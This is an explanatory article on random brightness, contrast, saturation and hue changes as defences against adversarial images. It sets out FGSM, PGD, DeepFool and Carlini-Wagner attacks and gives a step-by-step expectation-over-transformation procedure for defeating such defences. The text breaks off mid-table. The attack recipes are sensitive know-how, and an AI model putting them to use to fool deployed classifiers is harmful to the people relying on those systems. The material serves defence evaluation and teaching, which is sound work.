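# Random brightness changes as a defence against adversarial images, and how adaptive attacks defeat them

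## Adversarial images and the random brightness defence

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that an image classifier mislabels it. The classifier is a neural network, which performs a long series of arithmetic steps to compute a score for each possible label. The adjustable numbers in those steps, called parameters, are set by training on labelled pictures. Christian Szegedy and co-workers reported in 2014 that networks that are accurate on ordinary photographs fail on photographs with tiny, carefully chosen changes. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) shows a typical case, in which a network labels a photograph of a king penguin correctly but labels a near-identical copy "chihuahua".

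One of the least computationally demanding defences is to randomly change the brightness, contrast, gamma or colour of each image before classifying it. The attacker then cannot know in advance exactly which pixel values the network will receive. How much this should help depends on how attackers find their perturbations.

### The budget and the gradient

An adversarial image is x + r, where x is the original image, a list of n pixel values between 0 (black) and 1 (full intensity), and r is the perturbation. Without a limit on r, the attacker could simply paste in a different picture. The usual limit is a per-pixel budget ε, which allows every pixel to change but no entry of r to exceed ε in size. A budget of 8/255, about 0.031, lets each colour value move by up to eight of the 256 levels in an 8-bit image. The size of r can also be measured by the L2 distance, which is its Euclidean length,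 or the L0 distance, which counts the altered pixels. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, use all three measures and decline to say which comes closest to human perception.

Training a network uses gradients to adjust its parameters and lower a loss L(x, y), a number that is small when the network assigns high probability to the correct label y and large when it does not. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the pixels to raise the loss. The attacker's main tool is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, ∇L. It contains one number for each pixel value, which is how fast the loss rises if that value increases slightly. A single backward pass through the network computes all of these numbers.

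Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

The attacker raises each pixel value by ε where the gradient is positive, lowers it by ε where the gradient is negative, and then clips the result to the valid pixel range. The attack ignores the gradient's size because the limit of ε applies to each pixel separately. If the loss were a linear function of the pixels, the best attack would change every pixel by the full ε.

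Goodfellow and colleagues also explained why such small steps have such a large effect. A linear unit multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and adds up the products. If the weights have average magnitude m, a perturbation that matches their signs shifts the sum by ε · m · n, so the shift grows with image size even when the budget ε stays fixed. As an invented example, a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values. With weights of magnitude 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the aligned perturbation moves the sum by about 84. A perturbation of the same size with random signs would move it by about 0.16, because the positive and negative changes nearly cancel. An adversarial perturbation can therefore have a much larger effect than noise of the same strength. In their 2014 demonstration on GoogLeNet, a large photograph classifier of the time, a step no bigger than the smallest increment of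 an 8-bit image was enough to change the label.

A real network is only roughly linear, and one long step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short ones and recomputes the gradient after each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)) )

Here α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which moves any pixel value that differs from the original by more than ε to the nearest value within ε. Implementations usually also clip pixel values to the range 0 to 1, and often start from a random point within ε of the original image. With a single step of length ε from the original image, PGD reduces to FGSM.

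In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested whether the result of PGD depends on where the attack starts. For individual test images, they restarted it from 100,000 random points. The end points were far apart, but their losses were similar, with no extreme outliers. They therefore conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, which became a standard test. Their experiments used networks that always compute the same output for the same input, which a network with a random defence does not do.

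### Attacks that find the nearest mistake

FGSM and PGD raise the loss using a perturbation r within a fixed size limit. Two other attacks instead compute the smallest r that changes the label. The classifier divides the set of all possible images into regions, one per label, and the attacker wants the shortest path from x across the decision boundary.

DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, introduced, starts from a case with an exact answer. Suppose a classifier with two labels decides by the sign of f(x) = w · x + d. Its boundary is a flat surface, and the shortest way there is straight along w:

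r = − f(x) · w / ‖w‖²

A neural network's decision boundaries are usually curved, so DeepFool approximates the network as linear around the current point, moves to the boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the label changes. With more than two labels, each round estimates the distance to each rival label's boundary by dividing the gap between the rival's score and the original label's score by the length of the difference between their gradients. It then moves towards the closest boundary. The iterations tend to stop on the boundary itself, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiplied the final perturbation by 1.02 to push the image just past it.

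DeepFool is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation that fools the network, but it came much closer than FGSM. On GoogLeNet in 2015, the average DeepFool perturbation had 0.19% of the length of the image, compared with 4.7% for FGSM at the smallest ε that fooled 90% of the images.

The Carlini-Wagner attack followed a year later, and Carlini and Wagner reported less total distortion than the earlier attacks in every comparison on undefended networks. It folds the two aims, a small change and a wrong label, into one quantity to minimise:

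‖x′ − x‖² + c · f(x′)

The second term uses the logits, the raw scores Z that the network converts into probabilities. In the untargeted version, which accepts any wrong label, f(x′) is the correct label's logit minus the highest other logit, but never less than −κ. While the correct label has the highest logit, f is positive and the minimisation reduces it. Once another label leads by κ, f stays constant and the minimisation only reduces the size of the perturbation. The constant c sets the balance between the two terms, and a search over several values finds one that produces a wrong label with a small perturbation.

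Pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1. The attacker ensures this by writing x′ = ½(tanh(z) + 1) and optimising over z, which can take any value. *Torchattacks* (2020), which describes a software library of such attacks, gives this formulation and optimises it with Adam, a common training algorithm. *Tropical Bisectors and Carlini-Wagner Attacks* (2025) refines the attack to target one network design.

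When the margin κ is 0, the finished image lies barely on the wrong side of the boundary, as a DeepFool image does, and a slight change to the picture might move it back. A larger κ pushes the image farther past the boundary but makes the perturbation more visible.

### The defence as a procedure

The defender places a random photometric transformation, one that changes pixel values and leaves every pixel in its place, between the incoming image and the network:

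1. Draw the parameters afresh, for instance a brightness offset b from a uniform distribution.
2. Apply the transformation to the image.
3. Clip every value to the range from 0 to 1.
4. Classify the result.
5. If desired, repeat from step 1 and combine the outputs.

Xie and colleagues mainly advocated another random defence, which resizes the image and pads it with zeros, but in an appendix they also tried random changes to brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. Their ranges are a convenient reference point. The networks had been trained on images randomly altered within the same ranges, a routine way of getting more out of the data, so the defender can expect the networks to recognise ordinary images after these changes without retraining.

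The table gives common textbook forms of the operations, with those ranges where they exist. The last column follows algebraically from these forms and shows what each operation does to the perturbation r before clipping.

| Transformation | New pixel value | Range in the 2017 appendix | What becomes of r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, additive | x + b | b from −32/255 to 32/255 | unchanged |
| Brightness, multiplicative | a · x | not tested | multiplied by a |
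| Contrast | μ + k · (x − μ), with μ the image mean | k from 0.5 to 1.5 | its mean is unchanged, the rest multiplied by k |
| Gamma | x to the power γ | not tested | multiplied by roughly γ · x^(γ−1) |
| Saturation | g + s · (x − g), with g the pixel's grey value | s from 0.5 to 1.5 | its grey part is unchanged, its colour part multiplied by s |

Some software libraries take the contrast mean separately for each colour channel, and some change saturation by converting the image to hue, saturation and value (HSV) and scaling the saturation. Hue has no comparably simple formula in red, green and blue, so the program converts the image to HSV, where hue is a position on a colour circle, rotates every pixel's hue by the same random angle and converts back. Reds may shift towards orange and greens towards blue. Xie and colleagues allowed a shift of up to 0.2 in either direction, which is 72 degrees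 on the usual scale where the full circle is 1.

An offset of 32/255, about 0.125, is four times a typical attack budget of 8/255, but the two are hard to compare because the offset b shifts every pixel equally, while the perturbation r raises some pixels and lowers others. Adding b to x + r gives (x + b) + r, the brightened image with the perturbation intact, unless clipping removes it. A pixel at 0.95 that receives an offset of 0.125 is clipped to 1 whether or not the attacker added 0.03 to it, so the perturbation vanishes in the brightest areas, and in the darkest ones when b is negative. Gamma changes the perturbation unevenly even without clipping. At γ = 2, it halves the perturbation on a pixel of value 0.25 and enlarges it by half on a pixel of value 0.75.

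### One draw or several

The simplest version draws one random brightness change per image. This adds almost nothing to the running time, but the output for a given image can vary between attempts. Classifying several differently transformed copies and combining the outputs gives steadier results, but it requires one pass through the network per copy and makes the defence more predictable. As the number of draws grows, the combined output approaches a fixed average that depends only on the image and the distribution of the draws, and an attacker can in principle estimate that average too.

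Xie and colleagues used single draws in their main experiments and averaged 30 draws for their entry in a 2017 defence competition. They also tested between 1 and 30 draws, using resizing and padding rather than brightness changes. Extra draws brought slight gains in most settings, and clearer gains against iterative attacks that had taken a sample of the possible draws into account.

There are three usual ways of combining the outputs. A majority vote counts each draw's top label. Averaging probabilities first converts each draw's logits into probabilities that sum to 1 (the softmax function), then takes the mean for each label. Averaging logits takes the mean of the raw scores. In formula, with Z for the logits, t for the transformation and θᵢ for the parameters of draw i, the average probability over n draws is

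g(x) = (1/n) · Σᵢ softmax( Z( t(x; θᵢ) ) )

and the defender reports the label with the largest entry. The rules can disagree on the same outputs. Take a picture of a penguin, two possible labels and three draws, and record by how much the logit for "penguin" leads the logit for "chihuahua" in each (the numbers are made up).

| Lead of "penguin" in the three draws | Majority vote | Average probability | Average logit |
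|---|---|---|---|
| +0.4, +0.4, −3 | penguin | chihuahua (penguin has 0.41) | chihuahua |
| +2, +2, −8 | penguin | penguin (0.59) | chihuahua |

The vote ignores how clear each result was. Averaging the logits lets one extreme draw outweigh all the others, while averaging the probabilities limits the influence of any single draw because probabilities lie between 0 and 1.

Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, compared the three rules on clean images and on attacked images with ε = 16/255. Majority voting had poor clean accuracy (the share of unattacked images classified correctly), and average logits had poor robust accuracy (the share of attacked images classified correctly). They chose average probabilities, normally with 20 draws, as the best compromise. Their model mixed 18 kinds of transformation, including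 gamma, a joint random change of brightness, contrast and saturation, blurring, noise and geometric distortion. This design resembles Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), a 2019 defence that applies many random transformations in random order. Because the comparison used this mixture, its ranking is only a reasonable default for random brightness alone.

### What the attacker knows

A claim that a model is robust means little without a threat model, which specifies what the attacker can do and know. Carlini and Wagner assume the attacker has complete access to the network, including its parameters. They call this assumption conservative and realistic, because an attacker who can only query a model can train a substitute, attack the substitute, and use the resulting images against the original.

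For a random defence, the same principle extends to the transformation. The attacker knows which operations the defender applies and the distribution of their parameters, and can simulate as many draws as he likes. But he must commit to an image before the defender draws b, so he cannot know its value in advance. Xie and colleagues point out that in their own defence, even the defender does not know the values until test time.

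In an unaware attack, the attacker ignores this knowledge and computes r on the undefended network. An adaptive attack uses all of it, most directly by optimising the average loss over many simulated draws, a technique known as expectation over transformation (EOT). The choice of attack matters because measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound. A better attack might succeed on images where the tested one failed. For example, defensive distillation, which retrains a network on softened labels, had cut the success rate of the attacks then available from 95% to 0.5%. In 2016, Carlini and Wagner's new attacks succeeded against it on every image.

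When a defence is random, an evaluation must also define what counts as a successful attack. Sitawarin and colleagues computed each adversarial image once, submitted it ten times with fresh random draws, and reported the average accuracy. A stricter test of the defence would count an attack as successful if any one of several attempts fools the model. This suits situations in which the attacker may keep trying, such as an upload form with no limit on submissions.

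### Why the defence should raise the attacker's cost

Xie and colleagues argue that an iterative attack such as DeepFool overfits, tuning the perturbation r so closely to one network and one input that it may not survive even a simple change to the image. FGSM takes a single crude step and produces perturbations that are weaker but carry over better. To defend against these, Xie and colleagues proposed combining randomness with adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images as well as clean ones.

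For brightness changes, this argument holds only if the network is non-linear. In a linear unit, an offset b shifts the sum by the same amount for every image, attacked or not, so the attacker's contribution does not change. Modern networks consist largely of units that output zero below a threshold and rise linearly above it. Brightening an image switches some of these units on and others off, so the gradient at x + b can differ from the gradient at x, and a perturbation computed at one brightness may work poorly at another. Adversarial images just past the decision boundary should be the most fragile, since a small shift in the scores could restore the correct label.

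Making the transformation random is meant to stop the attacker from repeating the optimisation at the new brightness. If the offset were always 0.1, he could build it into his copy of the model and run PGD as usual. Against a random offset, he needs a single perturbation r that works for most of the possible values. Xie and colleagues counted 12,528 possible patterns for resizing and padding, and judged it computationally impossible to attack them all at once. Brightness alone allows only 65 offsets, from −32/255 to 32/255 in steps of 1/255, so a defender who follows this reasoning has reason to randomise contrast, saturation and hue as well.

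Even if an attacker samples only some of the possible draws, each one requires its own forward and backward pass through the network, so averaging ten of them makes every step take about ten times as much computation. The average is also only an estimate of the gradient he wants, and it varies from step to step because the draws are random. Sitawarin and colleagues, who studied the problem from the attacker's side, describe optimising with such noisy gradients as strictly harder than attacking a fixed model. The defender needs only one multiplication or addition per pixel and, with a single draw, one ordinary classification.

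## Results against an attacker who ignores the randomness

An attacker who ignores the randomness avoids this extra work, and the attack succeeds unless the random change happens to spoil the perturbation. Xie and colleagues call this a vanilla attack. Cohen and Giryes (2021), in *Simple Post-Training Robustness Using Test Time Augmentations and Random Forest*, call it a grey-box attack, because the attacker knows the network's parameters but not the processing around it. This should be the easiest test for a random defence, but random brightness changes fail large parts of it.

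### The 2017 test on ImageNet

An appendix to the 2017 paper by Xie and colleagues reports an early direct test of random brightness. They used 5,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection sorted into 1,000 categories, and all four of their networks classified every chosen photograph correctly before any attack. Three of the networks, Inception-v3, ResNet-v2-101 and Inception-ResNet-v2, had ordinary training. The fourth was a version of Inception-ResNet-v2 with adversarial training, on attack images made using several different networks.

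They attacked each undefended network with FGSM at budgets of 2/255, 5/255 and 10/255, and with the L2 versions of DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack. They then applied a random transformation to the finished adversarial images, classified the results, and averaged the accuracy over three runs.

Random brightness barely affected accuracy on clean images, leaving it between 99.6% and 99.8% on the four networks. None of the other photometric transformations brought it below 99.4%. Resizing with padding lowered it slightly more, to between 97.3% and 99.3%. The undefended networks score 100% only because of how the photographs were selected, so these figures measure how many correct answers stay correct after the transformation. The loss could be larger on photographs that are harder to classify.

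The results for Inception-v3 are as follows, with accuracy in per cent.

| Transformation | Clean | FGSM, 2/255 | FGSM, 5/255 | FGSM, 10/255 | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 33.2 | 31.1 | 33.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Brightness | 99.6 | 34.9 | 31.9 | 33.2 | 79.4 | 34.5 |
| Saturation | 99.6 | 34.2 | 31.8 | 33.5 | 82.6 | 39.2 |
| Contrast | 99.5 | 37.0 | 32.7 | 34.4 | 90.4 | 56.8 |
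| Hue | 99.4 | 38.1 | 33.9 | 36.4 | 95.0 | 72.1 |
| Resizing and padding | 97.3 | 65.1 | 54.5 | 52.4 | 98.3 | 96.9 |

Random brightness barely helps against FGSM, adding 1.7 percentage points of accuracy at the smallest perturbation budget and 0.2 at the largest. It restores the correct label on roughly four in five DeepFool images but only about one in three Carlini-Wagner images. Testing the defence with DeepFool alone would therefore make it look far more effective than testing it with FGSM.

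The other networks gave similar results. With random brightness, accuracy ranged from 62.8% to 82.3% against DeepFool and from 34.5% to 51.3% against Carlini-Wagner. The adversarially trained network classified 84% to 90% of its FGSM images correctly without randomness, and random brightness added at most 0.6 points. Random brightness was still weak against Carlini-Wagner when combined with adversarial training, and accuracy reached only 42.3%.

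Xie and colleagues also added random brightness changes to resizing and padding. Accuracy on attacked images changed by between −0.2 and +1.9 points compared with resizing and padding alone, depending on the network and the attack. Most of the combination's benefit therefore comes from resizing and padding.

### A linear example

A linear classifier offers a simple explanation of the difference between FGSM and DeepFool. Suppose an image has four pixel values, the weights are (3, −2, 2, −2), and the score is the weighted sum plus a constant. The classifier is correct when the score is positive, and the clean image scores 0.20. Assume that all four pixels are far enough from black and white that none needs clipping.

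An attacker with budget ε lowers the two pixels with positive weights and raises the two with negative weights. The score falls by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, 3 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 9. With ε = 8/255, it falls by 0.282, from 0.2 to −0.082, so the classifier gets the image wrong.

The defender now adds a random offset b to all four pixels. The weights sum to 3 − 2 + 2 − 2 = 1, so the score changes by b. The attacked image is therefore classified correctly only if b is greater than 0.082, or 21/255. If b is drawn uniformly between −32/255 and 32/255, this happens in 11/64 of draws, or about 17%. The clean image is classified correctly in every draw, because even the lowest offset only reduces its score from 0.20 to about 0.075.

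The share of draws that rescue the image depends on how far the attacker has gone past the boundary.

| Attacker's budget | Score before the offset | Draws that restore the correct label |
|---|---|---|
| 5.67/255 (stops at the boundary) | 0 | 50% |
| 6/255 | −0.012 | 45% |
| 7/255 | −0.047 | 31% |
| 8/255 | −0.082 | 17% |
| 9/255 | −0.118 | 3% |
| 9.22/255 | −0.125 | 0% |

An attacker who stops at the boundary loses about half the time, because any positive offset moves the image back. At a budget of about 9.2/255 he defeats every possible draw, without knowing that the defence exists. In general, with s for the clean score, B for the largest offset and wᵢ for the weights, every draw fails once

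ε ≥ ( s + B · |Σ wᵢ| ) / Σ |wᵢ|

The attack can shift the classifier's score in proportion to the sum of the weights' absolute values, but a brightness offset shifts it only in proportion to their ordinary sum, where positive and negative weights cancel. If the first weight were 2 instead of 3, the weights would sum to zero, so random brightness offsets would not change the score or correct any attacked image.

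Large images make this imbalance worse. Suppose the weights for a 299 by 299 pixel colour image are equal in size and random in sign. Their sum is then typically about 1/518 of the sum of their absolute values, so an offset of 32/255 on every pixel would move the score only about as far as an aligned perturbation of 0.06/255. That shift can still undo a DeepFool perturbation, since Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues extend it by only 2%.

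In the same example, combining several draws does not help when ε is 8/255. Averaging the scores over many draws brings the result back to −0.082, because positive and negative offsets cancel. A majority vote also fails, because 83% of the draws give the wrong label. Combining draws helps only on images that most single draws already classify correctly. On other images, it removes the chance that a single draw gives the correct label.

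Multiplying the pixels by a random factor has even less effect on a linear classifier. If the score has no constant term, multiplying every pixel by a positive factor multiplies the score by the same factor and cannot change its sign. If there is a constant term, the factor scales the image's contribution to the score but not the constant, so some random factors can make the classifier label an attacked image correctly again.

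### How far the example explains the results

FGSM always uses its full perturbation budget, so many of its successful images should lie well past the decision boundary. In the linear example, random brightness rescues few such images, so the gain from it should shrink as the budget grows. On Inception-v3, the gain falls from 1.7 points to 0.8 and then 0.2. DeepFool stops close to the boundary, and its images are much easier to rescue.

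The Carlini-Wagner attack also looks for a small perturbation, so something else must explain why its images survive random brightness changes better than DeepFool's. One possible reason is that Xie and colleagues used a positive margin κ, which would have put the images farther past the decision boundary than DeepFool's, but they do not report the value.

The flat boundary of the linear example is also too simple to explain the DeepFool results. With a flat boundary, offsets should rescue about half of the images, but they rescued between 63% and 82%. If the region with the wrong label is a narrow bulge reaching towards the original image, most changes will lead out of it. DeepFool also does not always find the nearest point of the boundary. *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) reports that DeepFool's perturbations do not generally meet the boundary at a right angle, as a shortest path would.

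Cohen and Giryes built a related defence on the hypothesis that the close neighbourhood of an adversarial image still contains enough information to recover the right label. Their defence classifies many copies of the image with random changes to brightness, contrast, saturation, hue and gamma, among other transformations, and then trains a second classifier on the pattern of outputs. Unlike a vote, the second classifier may recover the correct label even when most copies receive the wrong one.

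A large enough brightness change can also undo a confident mistake. *Traits & Transferability of Adversarial Examples against Instance Segmentation & Object Detection* (2018) describes an adversarial image of a golden retriever that a network labelled "tennis ball" with 76% confidence. Raising the exposure by 50% left the label and confidence almost unchanged, but raising it by 100% restored the label "golden retriever", with 43% confidence. If raising the exposure means multiplying the pixel values, doubling it pushes every value above 0.5 (on a 0 to 1 scale) to the maximum, which erases the perturbation there. It also erases image detail there, which may be why confidence in the correct label was so low. This is a single image, and the change is far larger than the offsets of up to 32/255 in the ImageNet test.

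### The overfitting explanation

Xie and colleagues attribute the difference between attacks to overfitting, meaning that iterative attacks tend to tune their perturbations too closely to one network. They use this mainly to explain the effect of resizing and padding, and do not discuss how far past the boundary each attack goes. Their experiments cannot separate the two explanations, because both of their iterative attacks also look for small perturbations. A better test would use an attack that takes many steps and also makes the largest perturbation allowed.

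Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) had already run such a test in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*. They attacked Inception v3 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with a budget of 16/255, then changed the brightness and contrast of the attacked images. For each attack they measured the destruction rate, which is the share of successfully attacked images that the network classifies correctly again after the transformation. An attack on an image is successful if the network classifies the clean image correctly and the attacked image incorrectly.

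The adversarial images came from FGSM and from a basic iterative method, which is PGD starting from the original image, with steps of 1/255. Changing brightness or contrast stopped less than 5% of the images from either attack from fooling the network. The 2017 test gave a similar figure for FGSM. At a budget of 2/255, FGSM fooled the network on 66.8% of the images, and random brightness gave a net gain of 1.7 points, equal to about 2.5% of the fooled images.

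Brightness changes destroyed 5% of the basic iterative images and 79% of the DeepFool images. Both attacks take many steps, so the difference suggests that DeepFool's perturbations are fragile mostly because of its small overshoot. The comparison is not exact, since the two tests used different brightness changes and different images, but the difference is large.

Overfitting still explains part of the results, since images from iterative attacks survived transformations less often than FGSM images did. Kurakin and colleagues also used an iterative attack that steers the image towards the label the network considers least likely. Brightness and contrast changes stopped up to 20% of those images from fooling the network. Blur, noise and JPEG compression stopped up to 80% or 90% of the images from iterative attacks, even though the attacks could change each pixel by up to 16/255.

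In a related experiment, Kurakin and colleagues printed the adversarial images and photographed the prints with a phone. Images that the network misclassified more confidently did not always survive better. For the basic iterative method at a budget of 16/255, photographing destroyed 40.4% of the adversarial images in a random sample, but 60.0% in a sample limited to images misclassified with at least 80% confidence. Each sample had only 102 images, but the other iterative attack gave a similar result at this budget, with 72.2% destroyed in the random sample and 87.5% in the confident one. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks often reach very high confidence through subtle adjustments among pixels, and that photographing destroys these adjustments.

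The two explanations therefore seem to apply to different transformations. Whether a perturbation survives a brightness change depends largely on how far it pushes the image past the decision boundary. When a transformation mixes or moves pixels, as a camera or JPEG compression does, survival also depends on how finely the attack has tuned the values of neighbouring pixels to each other.

Even an attacker unaware of the defence can avoid some of this overfitting. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes attacks designed only to make the perturbation robust to random noise. The resulting images also survived rotation, blur and JPEG compression better than images from ordinary attacks. A defence that depends on overfitting may therefore fail against an attacker who only wanted the images to work on other networks.

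### Changing pixel values and moving pixels

An additive brightness change leaves the perturbation r intact apart from clipping, so each entry is still multiplied by the same weight in the network's first layer. Resizing alters the perturbation itself, because each new pixel is a blend of old ones. For example, a perturbation might alternate between +ε and −ε along a row of pixels. With linear interpolation, it becomes zero at a new pixel halfway between two old ones, and half of ε at a new pixel a quarter of the way from a +ε pixel to a −ε pixel. The new pixels fall at varying positions between the old ones, so the perturbation keeps about half of its strength on average. Smooth parts of the picture, where neighbouring pixels are nearly equal, hardly change. Adversarial perturbations often vary sharply from pixel to pixel, so resizing can weaken them while leaving the picture recognisable.

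This also explains why resizing helps against FGSM when brightness does not. On Inception-v3, with a budget of 2/255, resizing and padding raised accuracy from 33.2% to 65.1%. The gain does not depend on enlarging the images. When Xie and colleagues instead shrank them to between 267 and 298 pixels on a side, accuracy was 63.1% against the same attack and 95.2% against Carlini-Wagner.

Resizing an image by a single pixel is enough to weaken an attack that doesn't account for it. In a test on 500 images, Xie and colleagues enlarged each image from 330 to 331 pixels on a side, with no randomness. On Inception-v3, accuracy rose from 30.8% to 56.2% against FGSM at 2/255, and from 2.6% to 97.8% against Carlini-Wagner. Shifting the image by one pixel without resampling gave only 39.6% against FGSM and 70.2% against Carlini-Wagner, although in that test the attacker had already optimised over three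 of the four possible positions.

Among the photometric transformations, the order in the Inception-v3 table roughly follows how much each one alters the perturbation, from additive brightness (least) to hue (most). Rotating the colours mixes the red, green and blue values, so part of a perturbation that the attacker put into one channel ends up in another, where the network applies different weights. Hue gave the best photometric result against both DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner on all four networks. This ordering is only suggestive, because Xie and colleagues did not match the ranges for strength. A hue shift of up to 72 degrees may simply be a larger disturbance than a brightness offset of up to 32/255.

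Random hue changes can also reduce accuracy, a risk that brightness changes don't carry. On the adversarially trained network, random hue lowered accuracy against FGSM at 10/255 from 90.2% to 88.0%. Adding it to resizing and padding lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 91.3%. A random transformation can push some attacked images over the decision boundary as well as bring others back, and when a network already resists an attack, more of the images are classified correctly and could be pushed into the wrong class.

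### Newer models and stronger unaware attacks

The 2016 and 2017 results concern networks that are now old. Su and Balogh (2025), in *ATAC*, made a similar comparison on CLIP, a model that turns an image and a set of text descriptions into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and classifies the image by finding the description whose embedding is closest. The attacker ran ten steps of PGD on undefended CLIP with a budget of 4/255.

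Su and Balogh's defence makes five transformed copies of the image and measures how each copy's embedding shifts from the original's. For an attacked image these shifts tend to point in a similar direction, while for a clean image they scatter. When the shifts agree closely enough, the defence uses their average to correct the embedding, then classifies the corrected version.

Random changes to brightness, contrast, saturation and hue gave CLIP almost no protection. Average accuracy on attacked images from five datasets was 2.74% with these changes, compared with 76.63% with flips and rotations and zero with no defence. The colour changes barely affected accuracy on clean images, which was about 65% in all three cases.

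The gap between 2.74% and 76.63% is consistent with the earlier contrast between photometric and geometric changes, but it does not measure how often a brightness change alone would restore the correct label. The correction happens only when the shifts agree, and colour changes may not trigger it. Su and Balogh cite earlier work in which colour changes disturbed CLIP's embeddings more than geometric ones did.

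Su and Balogh's method works better against attacks that continue past the decision boundary, unlike plain random brightness, which in the linear example most easily undoes attacks that stop early. When they stopped PGD as soon as the label changed, average accuracy over six datasets fell from about 81% to 54%. An attack that goes further leaves a clearer direction for the method to reverse. The high scores also depend on the attacker not knowing about the defence, since Su and Balogh's own adaptive attacks removed most of the gain.

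One of the methods that Su and Balogh used for comparison is closer to the 2017 defence. It classifies flipped and cropped copies of the image and combines the predictions, without correcting the embedding. Against PGD at 1/255, it raised average accuracy over 13 datasets from 3.2% to 35.4%, but at 4/255 only from 0.1% to 8.6%. Clean accuracy stayed at about 63%.

These figures are far below the 97% and 98% that resizing and padding achieved against Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool on Inception-v3. The model, data and exact transformations differ, so the attack may not explain the whole gap. But the budget alone caused the drop from 35.4% to 8.6%, which suggests that an attacker with a generous budget can defeat some geometric defences too, even without knowing about them.

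Xie and colleagues tested random brightness alone only against attackers who did not know about it. All four photometric transformations had done worse than resizing and padding against such attackers, so the researchers tested only resizing and padding against informed ones. The results of 79.4% against DeepFool and 34.5% against Carlini-Wagner therefore apply to an attacker who did not try to overcome the brightness change.

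## How an attacker averages over the random draws

The standard way to attack a random defence is expectation over transformation (EOT). *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) introduced it to make adversarial images and objects that still work when photographed from a new angle or in different light. The method treats each possible view as a random draw and optimises the image for the average over the draws. Attacking a random defence is an easier version of the same problem, because the attacker knows the exact distribution of the draws and does not have to guess how the lighting will vary.

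The method included random brightness changes from the start. The 2017 tests on flat images randomly rescaled, rotated and shifted each image, added noise, and offset its brightness by between −0.05 and 0.05. Athalye and colleagues altered 1,000 ImageNet photographs to make Inception-v3 give each one a randomly chosen wrong label, then tested each under 1,000 random draws. On average, the network gave the chosen wrong label in 96.4% of draws and the correct label in 0.9%.

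For printed objects, Athalye and colleagues used brightness offsets of up to 0.15 in either direction and brightness factors from 0.5 to 2. Xie and colleagues' defence allowed smaller offsets, up to 32/255 (about 0.125). The network labelled a 3D-printed turtle "rifle" in 82 of 100 photographs and "turtle" in two. These results cannot be converted into a robust accuracy at ε = 8/255, because the attack penalised visible colour differences instead of limiting the change to each pixel to ε. Athalye and colleagues also found that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation.

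### The average loss and its gradient

As before, t stands for the transformation and θ for its drawn parameters (for random brightness, the single number b). EOT looks for the image x′ within the budget that maximises the expected loss:

J(x′) = E_θ[ L( t(x′; θ), y ) ]

If the defender picks among K equally likely settings, the expectation is an ordinary average, and the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients:

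∇J(x′) = (1/K) · Σₖ ∇L( t(x′; θₖ), y )

The same exchange works for a continuous range of settings, under mild conditions that ordinary networks and brightness changes normally meet:

∇J(x′) = E_θ[ ∇L( t(x′; θ), y ) ]

The right-hand side contains only gradients that the attacker can compute. Once he fixes a draw, the defended model is an ordinary network with some extra arithmetic at the front. He therefore simulates n draws and averages their gradients:

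ĝ = (1/n) · Σᵢ ∇L( t(x′; θᵢ), y )

This estimate is correct on average even when n = 1. More draws only reduce its scatter.

If the brightness offset has only 65 possible values, the attacker can compute the exact gradient of J with 65 forward and backward passes, one for each value, instead of estimating it. With two random parameters of 65 values each, the exact gradient would take 4,225 passes per step, so sampling makes more sense.

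A high average loss can come with a low failure rate. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Take an invented example with two labels and ten draws. For one attacked image, the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 in nine draws and 0.0001 in the tenth, so it is right nine times out of ten, and the average loss is 1.02. For another image, the probability is 0.4 in every draw. The network is then always wrong, but the average loss is only 0.92. A loss that levels off once a draw has failed, such as the Carlini-Wagner margin, reduces this problem.

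### The attack step by step

Combined with PGD, the update is

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign( (1/n) · Σᵢ ∇L( t(xₜ; θᵢ), y ) ) )

and the whole attack runs as follows:

1. Start from the original image x, or from a random point within ε of it.
2. Draw n new sets of parameters from the defender's distribution.
3. Apply each set to the current image, including the defender's clipping, and compute the loss on each of the n results.
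4. Compute the gradient of each loss with respect to the current image, going back through the network and then through the transformation.
5. Average the n gradients.
6. Move every pixel value by α in the direction given by the sign of the average.
7. Return pixel values that have moved more than ε from the original to the nearest allowed value, and clip to the range from 0 to 1.
8. Repeat steps 2 to 7 until T steps are complete.
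9. Test the final image on draws that the attack has not used.

The budget ε applies to the image that the attacker submits. If the defender then multiplies all pixels by 1.5, the perturbation reaching the network can be as large as 1.5ε, even though the attacker stayed within the budget.

With n = 1, the attacker draws one new random brightness change at each step. This is already an adaptive attack, because the attacker optimises against a model that includes the transformation.

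### How the gradient passes through the transformation

In step 4, the backward pass through the network gives the gradient with respect to the transformed image. Call it g, with one entry gᵢ for each pixel value. The attacker needs the gradient with respect to the image he submits, and the chain rule of calculus converts one into the other. Applied to the formulas given earlier for each transformation, it produces these results:

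| Operation | Gradient for the submitted pixel value xᵢ |
|---|---|
| Brightness, additive (x + b) | gᵢ |
| Brightness, multiplicative (a · x) | a · gᵢ |
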